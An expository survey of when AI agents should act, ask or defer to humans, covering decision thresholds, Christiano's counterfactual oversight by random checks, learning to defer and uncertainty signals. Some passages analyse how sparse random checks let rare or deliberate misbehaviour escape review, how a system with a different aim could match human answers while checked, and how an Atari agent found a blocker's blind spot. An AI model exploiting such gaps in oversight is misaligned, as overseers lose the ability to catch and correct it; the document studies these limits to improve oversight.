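Let g be the probability that the user wants an appointment. The expected values are g for creating it, 0.7 + 0.1g for asking and 1 − 0.8g for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when g is below 0.33, creating the appointment is best when it is above 0.78, and asking is best in between. If the user is busy, so that an unwanted question is worth only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.71, and LookOut would more often do nothing or create the appointment without asking. If an unwanted appointment would also be worse for a busy user, the upper threshold would be higher.

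Horvitz let users set either the values or the two thresholds directly. He also found that people wanted more time with a long message than with a short one before accepting help, so LookOut waited before offering it. If the user didn't reply, it displayed an apology and disappeared. Waiting makes the interruption less disruptive, but help that comes too late is less useful.

### Asking partway through a task

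So far the agent has made one decision per case. An agent that works in many steps learns how the work is going as it proceeds, and can ask at any point. Shaikh models this with a "junior" language model that can hand its task to a more capable "senior" one. Each junior step costs κ, a handover costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. The senior is wrong with probability q, and the junior has at most T steps.

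After step t, the system has an estimate p_t of the probability that the junior's finished answer would be wrong. It updates the estimate using signals such as how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. If a signal is twice as common in runs that fail as in runs that succeed, seeing it doubles the estimated odds of failure. An estimate of 0.40 (odds of 2 to 3) would rise to 0.57 (odds of 4 to 3).

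The simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. The system hands over when

p_t > q + γ/L − (T − t)κ/L

At the last step, this is the break-even rule with γ in place of c. At earlier steps, the threshold is lower because a handover also saves the cost of the junior's remaining steps.

The rule leaves out a third option, working a little longer before deciding. Take L = 1, γ = 0.15, q = 0.10 and a current p of 0.40, so that handing over costs 0.25. One more step costs 0.002 and will show that p is either 0.10 or 0.70, with equal probability. If p is 0.10, the junior finishes at an expected cost of 0.10, and if p is 0.70, it hands over at a cost of 0.25. Including the extra step but no later ones, the expected cost is 0.177, compared with 0.25 for handing over at once. The extra step helps because the junior can base its decision on the new value of p, even though the expected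 value of p is still 0.40.

The full solution takes this into account at every step. Let V_t(p) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards. Before the last step,

V_t(p) = the smaller of γ + qL and κ + average of V_(t+1)(p_(t+1))

At the last step, the choice is between γ + qL and pL. Working backwards from there gives V at every earlier step. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always to hand over when p_t is at or above a threshold, which can differ from step to step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent given the eventual outcome, which he acknowledges is false for real language models. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* finds a similar rule for an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a person for it. When no other work remains on the task, the agent should search until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask.

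In Shaikh's simulation, with the costs above and 40 steps, the best policy hands over a task before the last step only when the probability of failure is at least 92%. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, the threshold drops to 25%. This policy handed over 40% of the tasks and got 96.0% right, at an average cost of 0.111 for computing and handovers. The simple rule handed over 68%, most of them after a single step, and got 93.4% right at a cost of 0.129. Both accuracy figures exceed the senior's own 90%, but only because the simulated senior is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, so Shaikh gives them no weight.

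Waiting is worthwhile because each step has a low cost. When Shaikh raised that cost tenfold, to 0.02, the best policy was to hand over during the first 20 steps almost regardless of the evidence. At that rate, all 40 steps would cost 0.80, over three times as much as using the senior.

### What a wrong estimate costs

All of these rules take p as given, but a deployed agent has only an estimate of it. An error in the estimate matters only if it puts p on the wrong side of the threshold. When it does, the loss is L times the distance between the true p and the break-even point, which can be no more than L times the error in the estimate. Shaikh's bound on the extra cost follows from this:

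extra cost ≤ L × average of |estimated p − true p|

The bound holds for the simple rule's threshold, where acting and asking cost the same. Other thresholds need an additional term.

Suppose the invoice agent puts its chance of a mistake on a hard invoice at 5% when it is actually 30%. It does not ask, which costs 50 × (0.30 − 0.09) = $10.50 more on average than asking. If it overestimates its chance of a mistake on an easy invoice and asks needlessly, it loses an average of 50 × (0.09 − 0.005) = $4.25. When the break-even point is low, overconfidence can cost much more than excessive caution.

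Shaikh tested this by making some of the simulated failures look exactly like successes. As their share of all failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over fewer tasks, down from 47% to 37%, even as its answers got worse. No threshold can catch those failures, because the signals don't distinguish them from successes. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimate before they refine the decision rule.

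His test on the 257 programming tasks used real signals from the smaller model, but a fixed threshold instead of the optimal one. Once the model had finished writing, the estimate ranked a random success above a random failure 76% of the time. Near the start it did so 51% of the time, little better than chance, so an early handover saves work but relies on weaker evidence. The system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all 257, compared with 62.3% for the smaller model alone. A system that let the smaller model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over generated about 43% more text to reach a similar result.

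Shaikh says the early handovers required almost no extra computing, because the system generated 2% less text than the smaller model working alone. But he counts a word from either model as the same amount of computing, even though the larger model has more than four times as many parameters. At realistic prices the help did add to the cost, although stopping early should still cost less than finishing answers that the system then throws away.

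## Predicting the human's answer instead of asking for it

Under the rules so far, an agent either acts on its own judgement or asks a human. Paul Christiano proposed an option in between, in which the agent predicts what a human would say if asked and acts on the prediction. He calls this a "human in the counterfactual loop", because the agent usually doesn't consult the human.

### How the loop works

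Christiano's Arbital essay describes what happens each time the system needs a human's judgement:

1. The system flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
2. It predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads.
3. It acts on that prediction, whether the coin came up heads or tails.
4. If the coin came up heads, the system also sends the case to the human. The answer can arrive long after the action, and the system uses it to improve later predictions.

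At this rate, the machine consults a human about ten times in a million decisions. At $4 a question, the price in the invoice example, those consultations cost about $40, while asking every time would cost $4 million. No machine has to wait for a reply, so one person can oversee thousands of them. That person can also spend hours on a case that the machine settled in seconds, which should reduce human error. Christiano suggests that the overseer could be a whole electorate, since there is time to hold a vote.

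Predicting the human's answer is useful mainly when nobody can write down everything the system should take into account. Christiano's example is a program that buys any asset it predicts will rise in price. This harmless-sounding rule can cause trouble if the asset is frozen, or if buying it is illegal or politically awkward. A program that predicts a human's reaction can detect such problems even if no one listed them in advance.

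Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce real consultations to zero. A person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. The system also needs examples to learn from, although a sophisticated system may need very few. For example, someone who says "Please be careful with those boxes" will presumably object to any plan that involves dropping them, and a capable system can work that out without past examples of dropped boxes. A weaker system may have to consult people regularly, but many similar systems can share the answers.

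### What random checks guarantee

Training examples can go out of date, or contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. The usual remedy is to keep collecting examples during deployment. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the loop as a stricter version of this remedy. The loop selects examples at random from the system's real decisions, and only after the system has made them.

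The order matters because a system that cannot predict which cases a human will check cannot behave well on those cases alone. If it acts badly in 20% of its decisions, a reviewer who checks a thousand of them will find about 200 bad ones. Christiano considers this more protection than most systems need, and doubts that researchers will ever have to choose training examples with a cryptographically secure random number generator. He wanted to know whether a nearly secure method could also be practical.

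Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the person must answer without being influenced by the prediction. A clerk who sees the agent's proposed answer first may agree with it, and the agent would then learn to make proposals that clerks accept. Dai also notes that a system can perform very badly while still adjusting to new conditions. With a sampling rate of 0.001%, even a system that got every decision wrong would make 100,000 mistakes, on average, before a human saw one.

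### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million decisions. The chance that a given decision is both a failure and one of those sent to a human is

0.000001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻¹¹

so a human sees a failure about once in 100 billion decisions. A system that made a million decisions a day would take some 274 years to get there and would fail about 100,000 times on the way. The number of failures before a human sees one depends only on the sampling rate, and making the failures rarer just spreads them over a longer time.

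| Share of decisions checked | Checks per million decisions | Average number of failures until a human sees one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 |

A clean record is also weak evidence. To be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in a million decisions, a reviewer would have to check about three million random cases and find no failures. At a minute per case, that would take 50,000 hours.

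Checking the riskiest decisions more often would help. If every disaster falls within a recognisable class that makes up one in a thousand decisions, checking 1% of that class still takes only ten checks per million decisions. A human would then see one in every hundred disasters instead of one in every 100,000. But someone has to know beforehand which class the disasters will fall in.

The guarantee still holds in all these cases, because failures are equally common among checked and unchecked decisions. But it only covers averages, which can look good even when a rare failure would be disastrous. Suppose one system makes a $1 mistake in 1% of its decisions, and another makes a $1 billion mistake in one decision per million. The second disagrees with its overseer 10,000 times less often, and a thousand random checks would almost certainly find nothing wrong with it, but its expected loss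 is $1,000 per decision, compared with one cent for the first. A system that deliberately misbehaved only once would also have a 99.999% chance of escaping review.

Christiano treats disasters as a separate problem. His later post *low stakes alignment* restricts the argument from average behaviour to situations where no small number of decisions matters much. There, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to a multiple of

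ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can change the outcome, k is the number of decisions before new training takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The loss per decision shrinks as T grows, so a system that keeps retraining eventually makes up for its early mistakes. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is empty.

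For disasters that must not happen even once, Christiano's *learning with catastrophes*, from 2016, replaces random checks with a deliberate search before deployment. A second program, the adversary, invents situations in which the agent might do something catastrophic. A reviewer judges the result, and the agent trains on every failure the adversary finds. Christiano says this approach has serious problems and cannot work on its own, since the adversary may miss situations that the real world later produces. (The reviewer is available only in training. An agent that can ask before acting is in a different position, and theorists have calculated how many questions it needs to avoid irreparable mistakes.)

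Researchers are still looking for a better method than random checks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. ARC's successes in 2025 were on mathematical objects much simpler than a working language model.

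In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions, so they can extrapolate to more questions than they tested. Their forecasts work for up to a thousand times as many, which falls short of Christiano's example, where the system makes 100,000 decisions for each one a human checks. Another approach is to train a program to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) finds that no earlier training method for this beats a simple baseline, which collects examples by random sampling and trains a model on them. The baseline can't start training until random sampling has found some examples.

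### Poor predictions and systems that do not cooperate

In a Future of Life Institute grant summary, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Christiano says the project must address the harm caused by wrongly predicting the human operator. His essay concedes that a system with a weak understanding of people may make errors that a real overseer would catch. He argues that it will at least not fail by pursuing different goals from the overseer's. Its errors can still do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

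Even a weak predictor may do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. Christiano suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and comparing how well the machine and a hurried human predict the conclusion those people reach. If the machine does better, the case for putting the hurried human back in charge is much weaker.

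Christiano also concedes that every form of oversight requires the system to "go along with it". A flexible system that aimed to cut people out would have many opportunities, and the predictor gives it one more component to interfere with. He considers this a minor addition to the existing weak points, such as the communication channel and the human's own understanding. Dai raises a related worry, that training may produce a system with a different aim from the intended one. Such a system could match the human's answers for as long as that served its aim, and the checked cases would not reveal the difference.

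### A trained substitute for a human overseer

In 2017, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a classifier could take over from a human who was really in the loop. A reinforcement learning agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, and they wanted one that could learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. Since nothing that happens in an Atari game is catastrophic, they picked an outcome in each of three games and declared it so:

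- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

Saunders and colleagues had a human watch an agent play a slowed-down game, frame by frame, for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the human blocked the move, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate these decisions, and set it to block even slightly suspicious moves, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

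In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempted catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

An agent that received penalties but was not blocked kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

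In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently never learned to recognise this as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

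The agent tried moves at random, and reward reinforced whichever ones got past the Blocker, so training amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, whether or not the agent intended it. Continued random checks would eventually have revealed the problem. At 0.002 deaths per frame, a human checking one frame in 100,000 would have seen one death per 50 million frames, or one in about 100,000 deaths. Checking one frame in 1,000 would have shown the human one in about 1,000 deaths.

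Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human labour harder tasks would take:

human time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which took about 4.4 hours to collect. It took only hours because the agent was still attempting catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms to explore and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year. They proposed letting the human rest until the agent neared an unfamiliar or dangerous state, but noted that the system for calling the human back must never miss a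 new kind of catastrophe.

### From Atari to robots and permission prompts

Robotics researchers have since automated much of the overseer's work. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A second learned policy decides when the arm should act alone and when one of two automatic helpers should take over. Much like duo-ai's coordinator, this policy learns from the task's reward minus a penalty for each use of a helper, so it does not have to predict a human. The system periodically withholds help to measure what the arm can now do by itself.

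The human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a method that relied on a human operator. The average success rate rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. However, a badly folded towel does little harm, and Lin and colleagues kept a human ready to take over for safety.

Software agents more often face Christiano's question of whether a particular user would approve. Claude Code's auto mode similarly replaces Anthropic's permission prompts with a classifier that checks each action. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various imaginary situations, then predicted each person's held-out answers from their other answers and from those of similar people.

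The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. A program that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time, because people had granted that share of the requests in the data. The system also granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused, which amounts to about 47 disclosures against the user's wishes in every 1,000 requests. For payment details, however, it refused most of the requests that users would have allowed. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest.

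*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals and refusals to learn when it can proceed without asking. In a test with a simulated cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed approval and two that did not. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test involved only 11 file changes, too few to show which approach is better.

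Past approvals are also a doubtful guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A predictor trained on those approvals would learn to predict approval as readily as a tired user gives it. Christiano wanted the system to predict the answer people would give after careful thought, which a log of hurried clicks does not contain. Developers could collect such answers by paying someone to carefully consider a few past requests chosen at random.

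## Learning from past cases which ones to hand over

A log of an expert's past answers can show what the expert would say next. If someone later established the right answer in each case, the log also shows where the expert is reliable. An agent with such records can learn which cases to handle itself and which to hand over.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach *learning to defer*. A single model reads a case and outputs either a label, such as a diagnosis, or "defer". Each training record contains the case, the correct label and the expert's answer. The loss on one case is

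[model answers and is wrong] + [model defers] × ([expert is wrong] + c)

where the square brackets again equal 1 (true) or 0 (false), and c is the query cost as a fraction of the cost of a mistake.

If the expert is equally reliable on every case, learning which cases to hand over amounts to Chow's reject rule. If the expert's reliability varies, the model can learn to keep difficult cases that the expert handles even worse. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas that lack pigment, which a doctor might detect less reliably than the model.

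The researchers tested this with data on whether criminal defendants reoffended. The simulated expert had information that the model lacked, but they reversed 30% of its answers about younger defendants, so the expert was less accurate overall than the model. A model that learned to defer sent fewer of the younger defendants' cases to the expert. The best combinations of model and expert were more accurate than either alone.

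### A loss that training can follow

Neural networks learn through small adjustments that reduce the loss. The loss above counts mistakes, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the count usually doesn't show which adjustments would help. Other search methods also run into trouble, even with very simple models. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied models that use one straight boundary to classify cases and another to decide which to defer. Even when a pair of boundaries with no errors exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect straight boundary whenever one exists.

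Developers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the true loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Madras and colleagues used a surrogate that weights the model's loss and the expert's loss by a learned probability of deferring. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a version of it for several labels is not consistent. When they tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring did not reduce the surrogate loss.

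Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more label. The network gives every label and "defer" a positive share s, and the shares add up to one. The loss on a case with correct label y is

−log s_y − [expert is right] × log s_defer

Training thus raises the share of the correct label in every case, and the share of "defer" whenever the expert was right. Write η_i for the probability that label i is correct, and e for the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is lowest when

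s_i = η_i / (1 + e) and s_defer = e / (1 + e)

"Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best label. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The labels' shares are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06, and "defer" gets 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert were right only half the time, "defer" would get 0.33 and the best label 0.40. If a query has cost c, the expert's probability of being right must exceed the best label's by more than c. This is the break-even rule with error rates learned for each case.

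The guarantee assumes a flexible model. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues constructed data that a pair of straight boundaries could handle perfectly, but all the earlier methods they tried failed to find a good pair. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses that are consistent in the usual sense and also work when a limited model can achieve zero error.

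### Giving up on the expert's cases

Suppose an agent and a clerk process 100 invoices, 60 domestic and 40 foreign. The clerk gets every domestic invoice right but can only guess at the foreign ones and gets half right. The agent is so simple that it can learn only one of two rules. Rule A gets 51 domestic and 24 foreign invoices right, and rule B gets 30 domestic and all 40 foreign ones right.

| Arrangement | Invoices right |
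|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 80 |
| Agent alone, rule A | 75 |
| Agent alone, rule B | 70 |
| Rule A, agent hands over the invoices it is least sure of (foreign) | 71 |
| Rule A, agent hands over the invoices the clerk does better (domestic) | 84 |
| Rule B, agent hands over the domestic invoices | 100 |

An agent trained without regard to the clerk learns rule A. Adding a confidence threshold afterwards makes the results worse, because it sends the clerk the foreign invoices. Comparing the agent's reliability with the clerk's helps, but the agent still gets 16 foreign invoices wrong. Only joint training produces rule B, because it doesn't count the agent's errors on invoices that the clerk will handle.

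Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations of a similar problem, in which the expert was good at one of two groups and the model could draw only one straight boundary. Joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than training separately and then comparing the model's confidence with the expert's. It had this advantage only when the label term was removed from the loss wherever the expert was right. With the term left in, training still pushed the model to fit both groups, and joint training only matched the accuracy of separate training.

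A more flexible agent could learn to read both kinds of invoice, so it would have less to gain from joint training. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) measured flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that a type of model can label in every possible way. They proved that for any type of classifier, there are data and an expert for which joint training lowers the error rate by at least 1/(d + 1). This minimum is 10 percentage points for d = 9 and 0.1 points for d = 999.

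Experiments with neural networks fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag's method beat the comparison of confidences by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, it got 70.12% right, while the comparison of confidences got 62.33%.

For language models, handing over the cases closest to the decision threshold can work about as well as learning which cases to hand over. In *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026), a small model identified what caused each emotion in a conversation, and a larger model was available for about 10% of the judgements. Sending the larger model the judgements closest to the small model's decision threshold raised the small model's score by 2.64 to 3.88 points. This was competitive with using a separate program trained to predict where the larger model's answer would help.

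### Choosing what the expert sees

An expert's error rate also depends on the information the expert has. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as retrieved documents or further details of a transaction. It must choose before it sees the advice. Each pair's total is the expert's expected loss with that advice, plus a fee for the expert and a fee for the source. The best policy finds the advice option with the lowest total for each expert, counting no advice as an option, and then picks the expert with the lowest total.

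One natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice, and it can pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without advice. With exponential losses, however, the surrogate ranks each expert by

2 × √(cost without advice × cost with advice)

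which is 0.6 for expert 1 and 0.4 for expert 2. Expert 1 loses because of an expensive source that nobody would use.

Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each pair's error rate relative to a reference expert who gets no advice. For example, a pair might be wrong in 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those the reference gets wrong. If the reference is wrong in 20% of all cases, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Developers know the reference's result for every training record, so even records without paid advice help them estimate it.

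In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, this method had the lowest average cost at every advice fee, but the margins were small. At one fee, its fact-checking cost was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the standard surrogate applied to expert–advice pairs. All the experts were computer models, and people may use advice differently.

### Learning on the job

A new customer-support system may have no records. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that builds them up as it works. Questions arrive one at a time, and a language model converts each into a point in d-dimensional space, with similar questions close together. For each question, the system either guesses one of N possible answers or asks an expert who is always right.

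| Choice | Payoff | Value in the experiments | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess correctly | β | +1 | Nothing |
| Ask the expert | α | −1 | The correct answer |
| Guess wrongly | γ | −10 | Nothing |

Because a wrong guess goes unnoticed, the system can repeat it indefinitely. If only the current question mattered, the system should guess when its chance of being wrong is below 2/11, or about 18%. But asking also adds a labelled example that helps with later questions, so it can be worthwhile even below that threshold.

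Réveillard and colleagues first analyse a cautious algorithm, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier. It assumes that the questions with a given answer form a convex region, which means that any point between two members of the region also belongs to it. Suppose the questions lie on a line and the expert has given the same answer at 0.2 and 0.5. A question at 0.3 must then have that answer too, but a question at 0.6 might not. The algorithm works as follows:

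1. For each answer, keep all the points to which the expert has given that answer.
2. When a new question falls inside the convex hull of one of these sets, the smallest convex shape containing its points, give that answer.
3. Otherwise, ask the expert and add the new point to the set for the expert's answer.

If the assumption holds, the algorithm never guesses wrongly. Its regret, compared with an agent that can consult the expert for free, is β − α for each query. When the questions lie on a line, its expected regret over T questions is at most

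2(β − α) × N × log(T + 1)

With ten possible answers, that means at most 184 queries on average in the first 10,000 questions and 276 in the first million. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

In d dimensions the bound grows as (log T)^d if the questions are spread fairly evenly. Such a bound is of little use for text, because the largest language model in the experiments represented text in 4,096 dimensions. The hulls cover little of the space until the number of examples is exponential in d, so the algorithm would ask about almost everything.

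A simpler algorithm, the Center-based Classifier, asks about every question until it has a good estimate of the average point for each answer, then always picks the answer with the nearest average. If the questions form well-separated clusters of equal size and T is at most e^d, its regret is proportional to N log N. The algorithm intended for practice, the Generalized Hull-based Classifier, also guesses outside the hulls. It picks the answer with the nearest hull if the distance to that hull is at most τ times the distance to any other. When τ is 0, this is the same as the cautious algorithm. When τ is 1, it almost never asks once every answer has an example. No regret bound is known for values in between.

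Réveillard and colleagues tested the algorithms on questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups by shared answer. The generalised algorithm had the lowest regret, and its lead over the closest competitor widened over time. The Center-based Classifier did badly because it needed too many questions to estimate the averages with so many groups.

These results use the value of τ that turned out best. In deployment, developers would have to choose τ without knowing how many of the system's guesses were wrong, so they would need to check some guesses separately.

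### Scarce records and changing experts

Learning to defer requires cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one. For a chest X-ray, these could be a reading by the radiologist who will receive the deferred cases and a consensus of three others. Charusaie and colleagues point out that when such records are scarce, training the classifier separately can work better, because it can also learn from cases the expert never saw.

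Another option is to predict the missing expert answers. Mozannar and Sontag used human annotators' answers on 5,000 images to estimate where a typical annotator would err on 50,000 others. Their system got 96.29% of the test images right, compared with 95.22% for the simulated annotator alone. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025), about 50 labelled cases per expert closed most of the gap to a system with complete records, provided the labels were high quality.

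Records also go out of date as experts tire or improve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real image annotators over a session. For an annotator who got much worse late in the session, ordinary learning to defer was 90.38% accurate. A system that also used the time and the expert's recent results reached 93.70%. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern over a session, which would not help with an unexpected change. Recent results can reveal such a change, but only while the system keeps asking. Once it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot tell when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest an occasional query to check.

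*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds such exploration into its algorithm, for experts who come and go as well as change. At decision t, the system chooses at random among all labels and available experts with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, which is 10% at the thousandth decision and 1% at the millionth. Under the paper's assumptions, regret over T decisions grows at most as T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per decision halves each time the number of decisions grows eightfold. But some of the random choices are labels, so a hospital using this system would sometimes issue random diagnoses.

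Joint training makes an agent more dependent on its expert. If the clerk leaves, the agent with rule B gets 70 invoices right, five fewer than an agent trained to work alone. Distribution shift is also a problem. When the invoice agent receives its first medical bill, it has no record of how well it or the clerk handles medical bills. The network still computes a share for "defer", but nothing in training ensures that the share is high. An agent trained without its expert has no such share, so it needs some other sign that it can't handle a case.

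## How an agent can tell that its competence has run out

Researchers have derived several numerical signals from an agent's own computations and from its developers' records of training. Each signal is supposed to change when the agent faces a situation it can't handle. None requires the expert's past answers, so an agent can use them even if it has never worked with its expert.

### Turning a signal into a query

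A network that chooses among fixed actions first gives each action a raw score, called a *logit*. It then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all actions j)

The simplest signal is the highest of these probabilities. If it is only 30%, the policy presumably has no strong basis for choosing that action over the others. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account, while the *margin* is the gap between the top two. These signals can rank situations differently. Suppose a policy's four actions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in one situation and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 in another. The highest probability is the same in both. The policy is less certain in the first situation when measured by margin (0 against 0.2), but less certain in the second when measured by entropy (1.92 bits against 1.72).

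Developers can also use the highest logit, because converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, 88% and 12%. If an unfamiliar scene lowered every logit equally, the highest logit would fall but the probabilities would stay the same.

An agent can also compare the choices of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that the input is new. However, running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

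All these signals measure doubt about what to do. An anomaly detector instead measures how unusual the situation is. One common detector, Deep SVDD, is a separate network that maps each observation to a point. Its training pulls the points for familiar observations as close as possible to a common centre, and a new observation's distance from the centre is its anomaly score. The detector's input can be the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it, meaning the numbers in one of the agent's later layers. (Theorists often assume that an agent can measure its exact distance from known cases, which is more than any of these detectors provides.)

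The agent asks when a signal crosses a threshold, which developers can set without an expert by recording the signal during training and picking a percentile. An agent that asks whenever its highest probability is below the 20th percentile of the training values would have asked at 20% of the steps in training. If the signal responds to unfamiliar situations, the agent should ask more than 20% of the time in those situations.

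### The agent that ran right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in deployment. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In the original levels, the coin is always at the far right, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning collects it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. It still cleared the gaps and avoided the monsters, so it had not lost any skill. "Get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in the agent's experience showed which one its developers wanted.

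Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could solve this problem:

1. They trained a weak agent on the original levels.
2. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin moved, to serve as the expert.
3. The weak agent played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever its signal crossed the threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step, and then the weak agent carried on.

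The agent scored 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Trinh and colleagues did not assign a penalty to queries, since the penalty depends on the application. They varied the threshold and compared the methods' average rewards at equal ask-for-help percentages, so no method gained an advantage by asking more often.

The first five signals tested were based on the agent's choice of action: the highest probability, the highest logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action the agent drew. With any of the five, the agent did better than without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the differences between them were not significant.

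But the agent usually asked too late. Most of its queries came at the right-hand wall, and it rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the only change from training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed at the wall that the coin was missing. A simpler explanation is that training levels used to end at the wall, so an agent still playing there was in a situation it had seldom met, whether or not it knew about coins.

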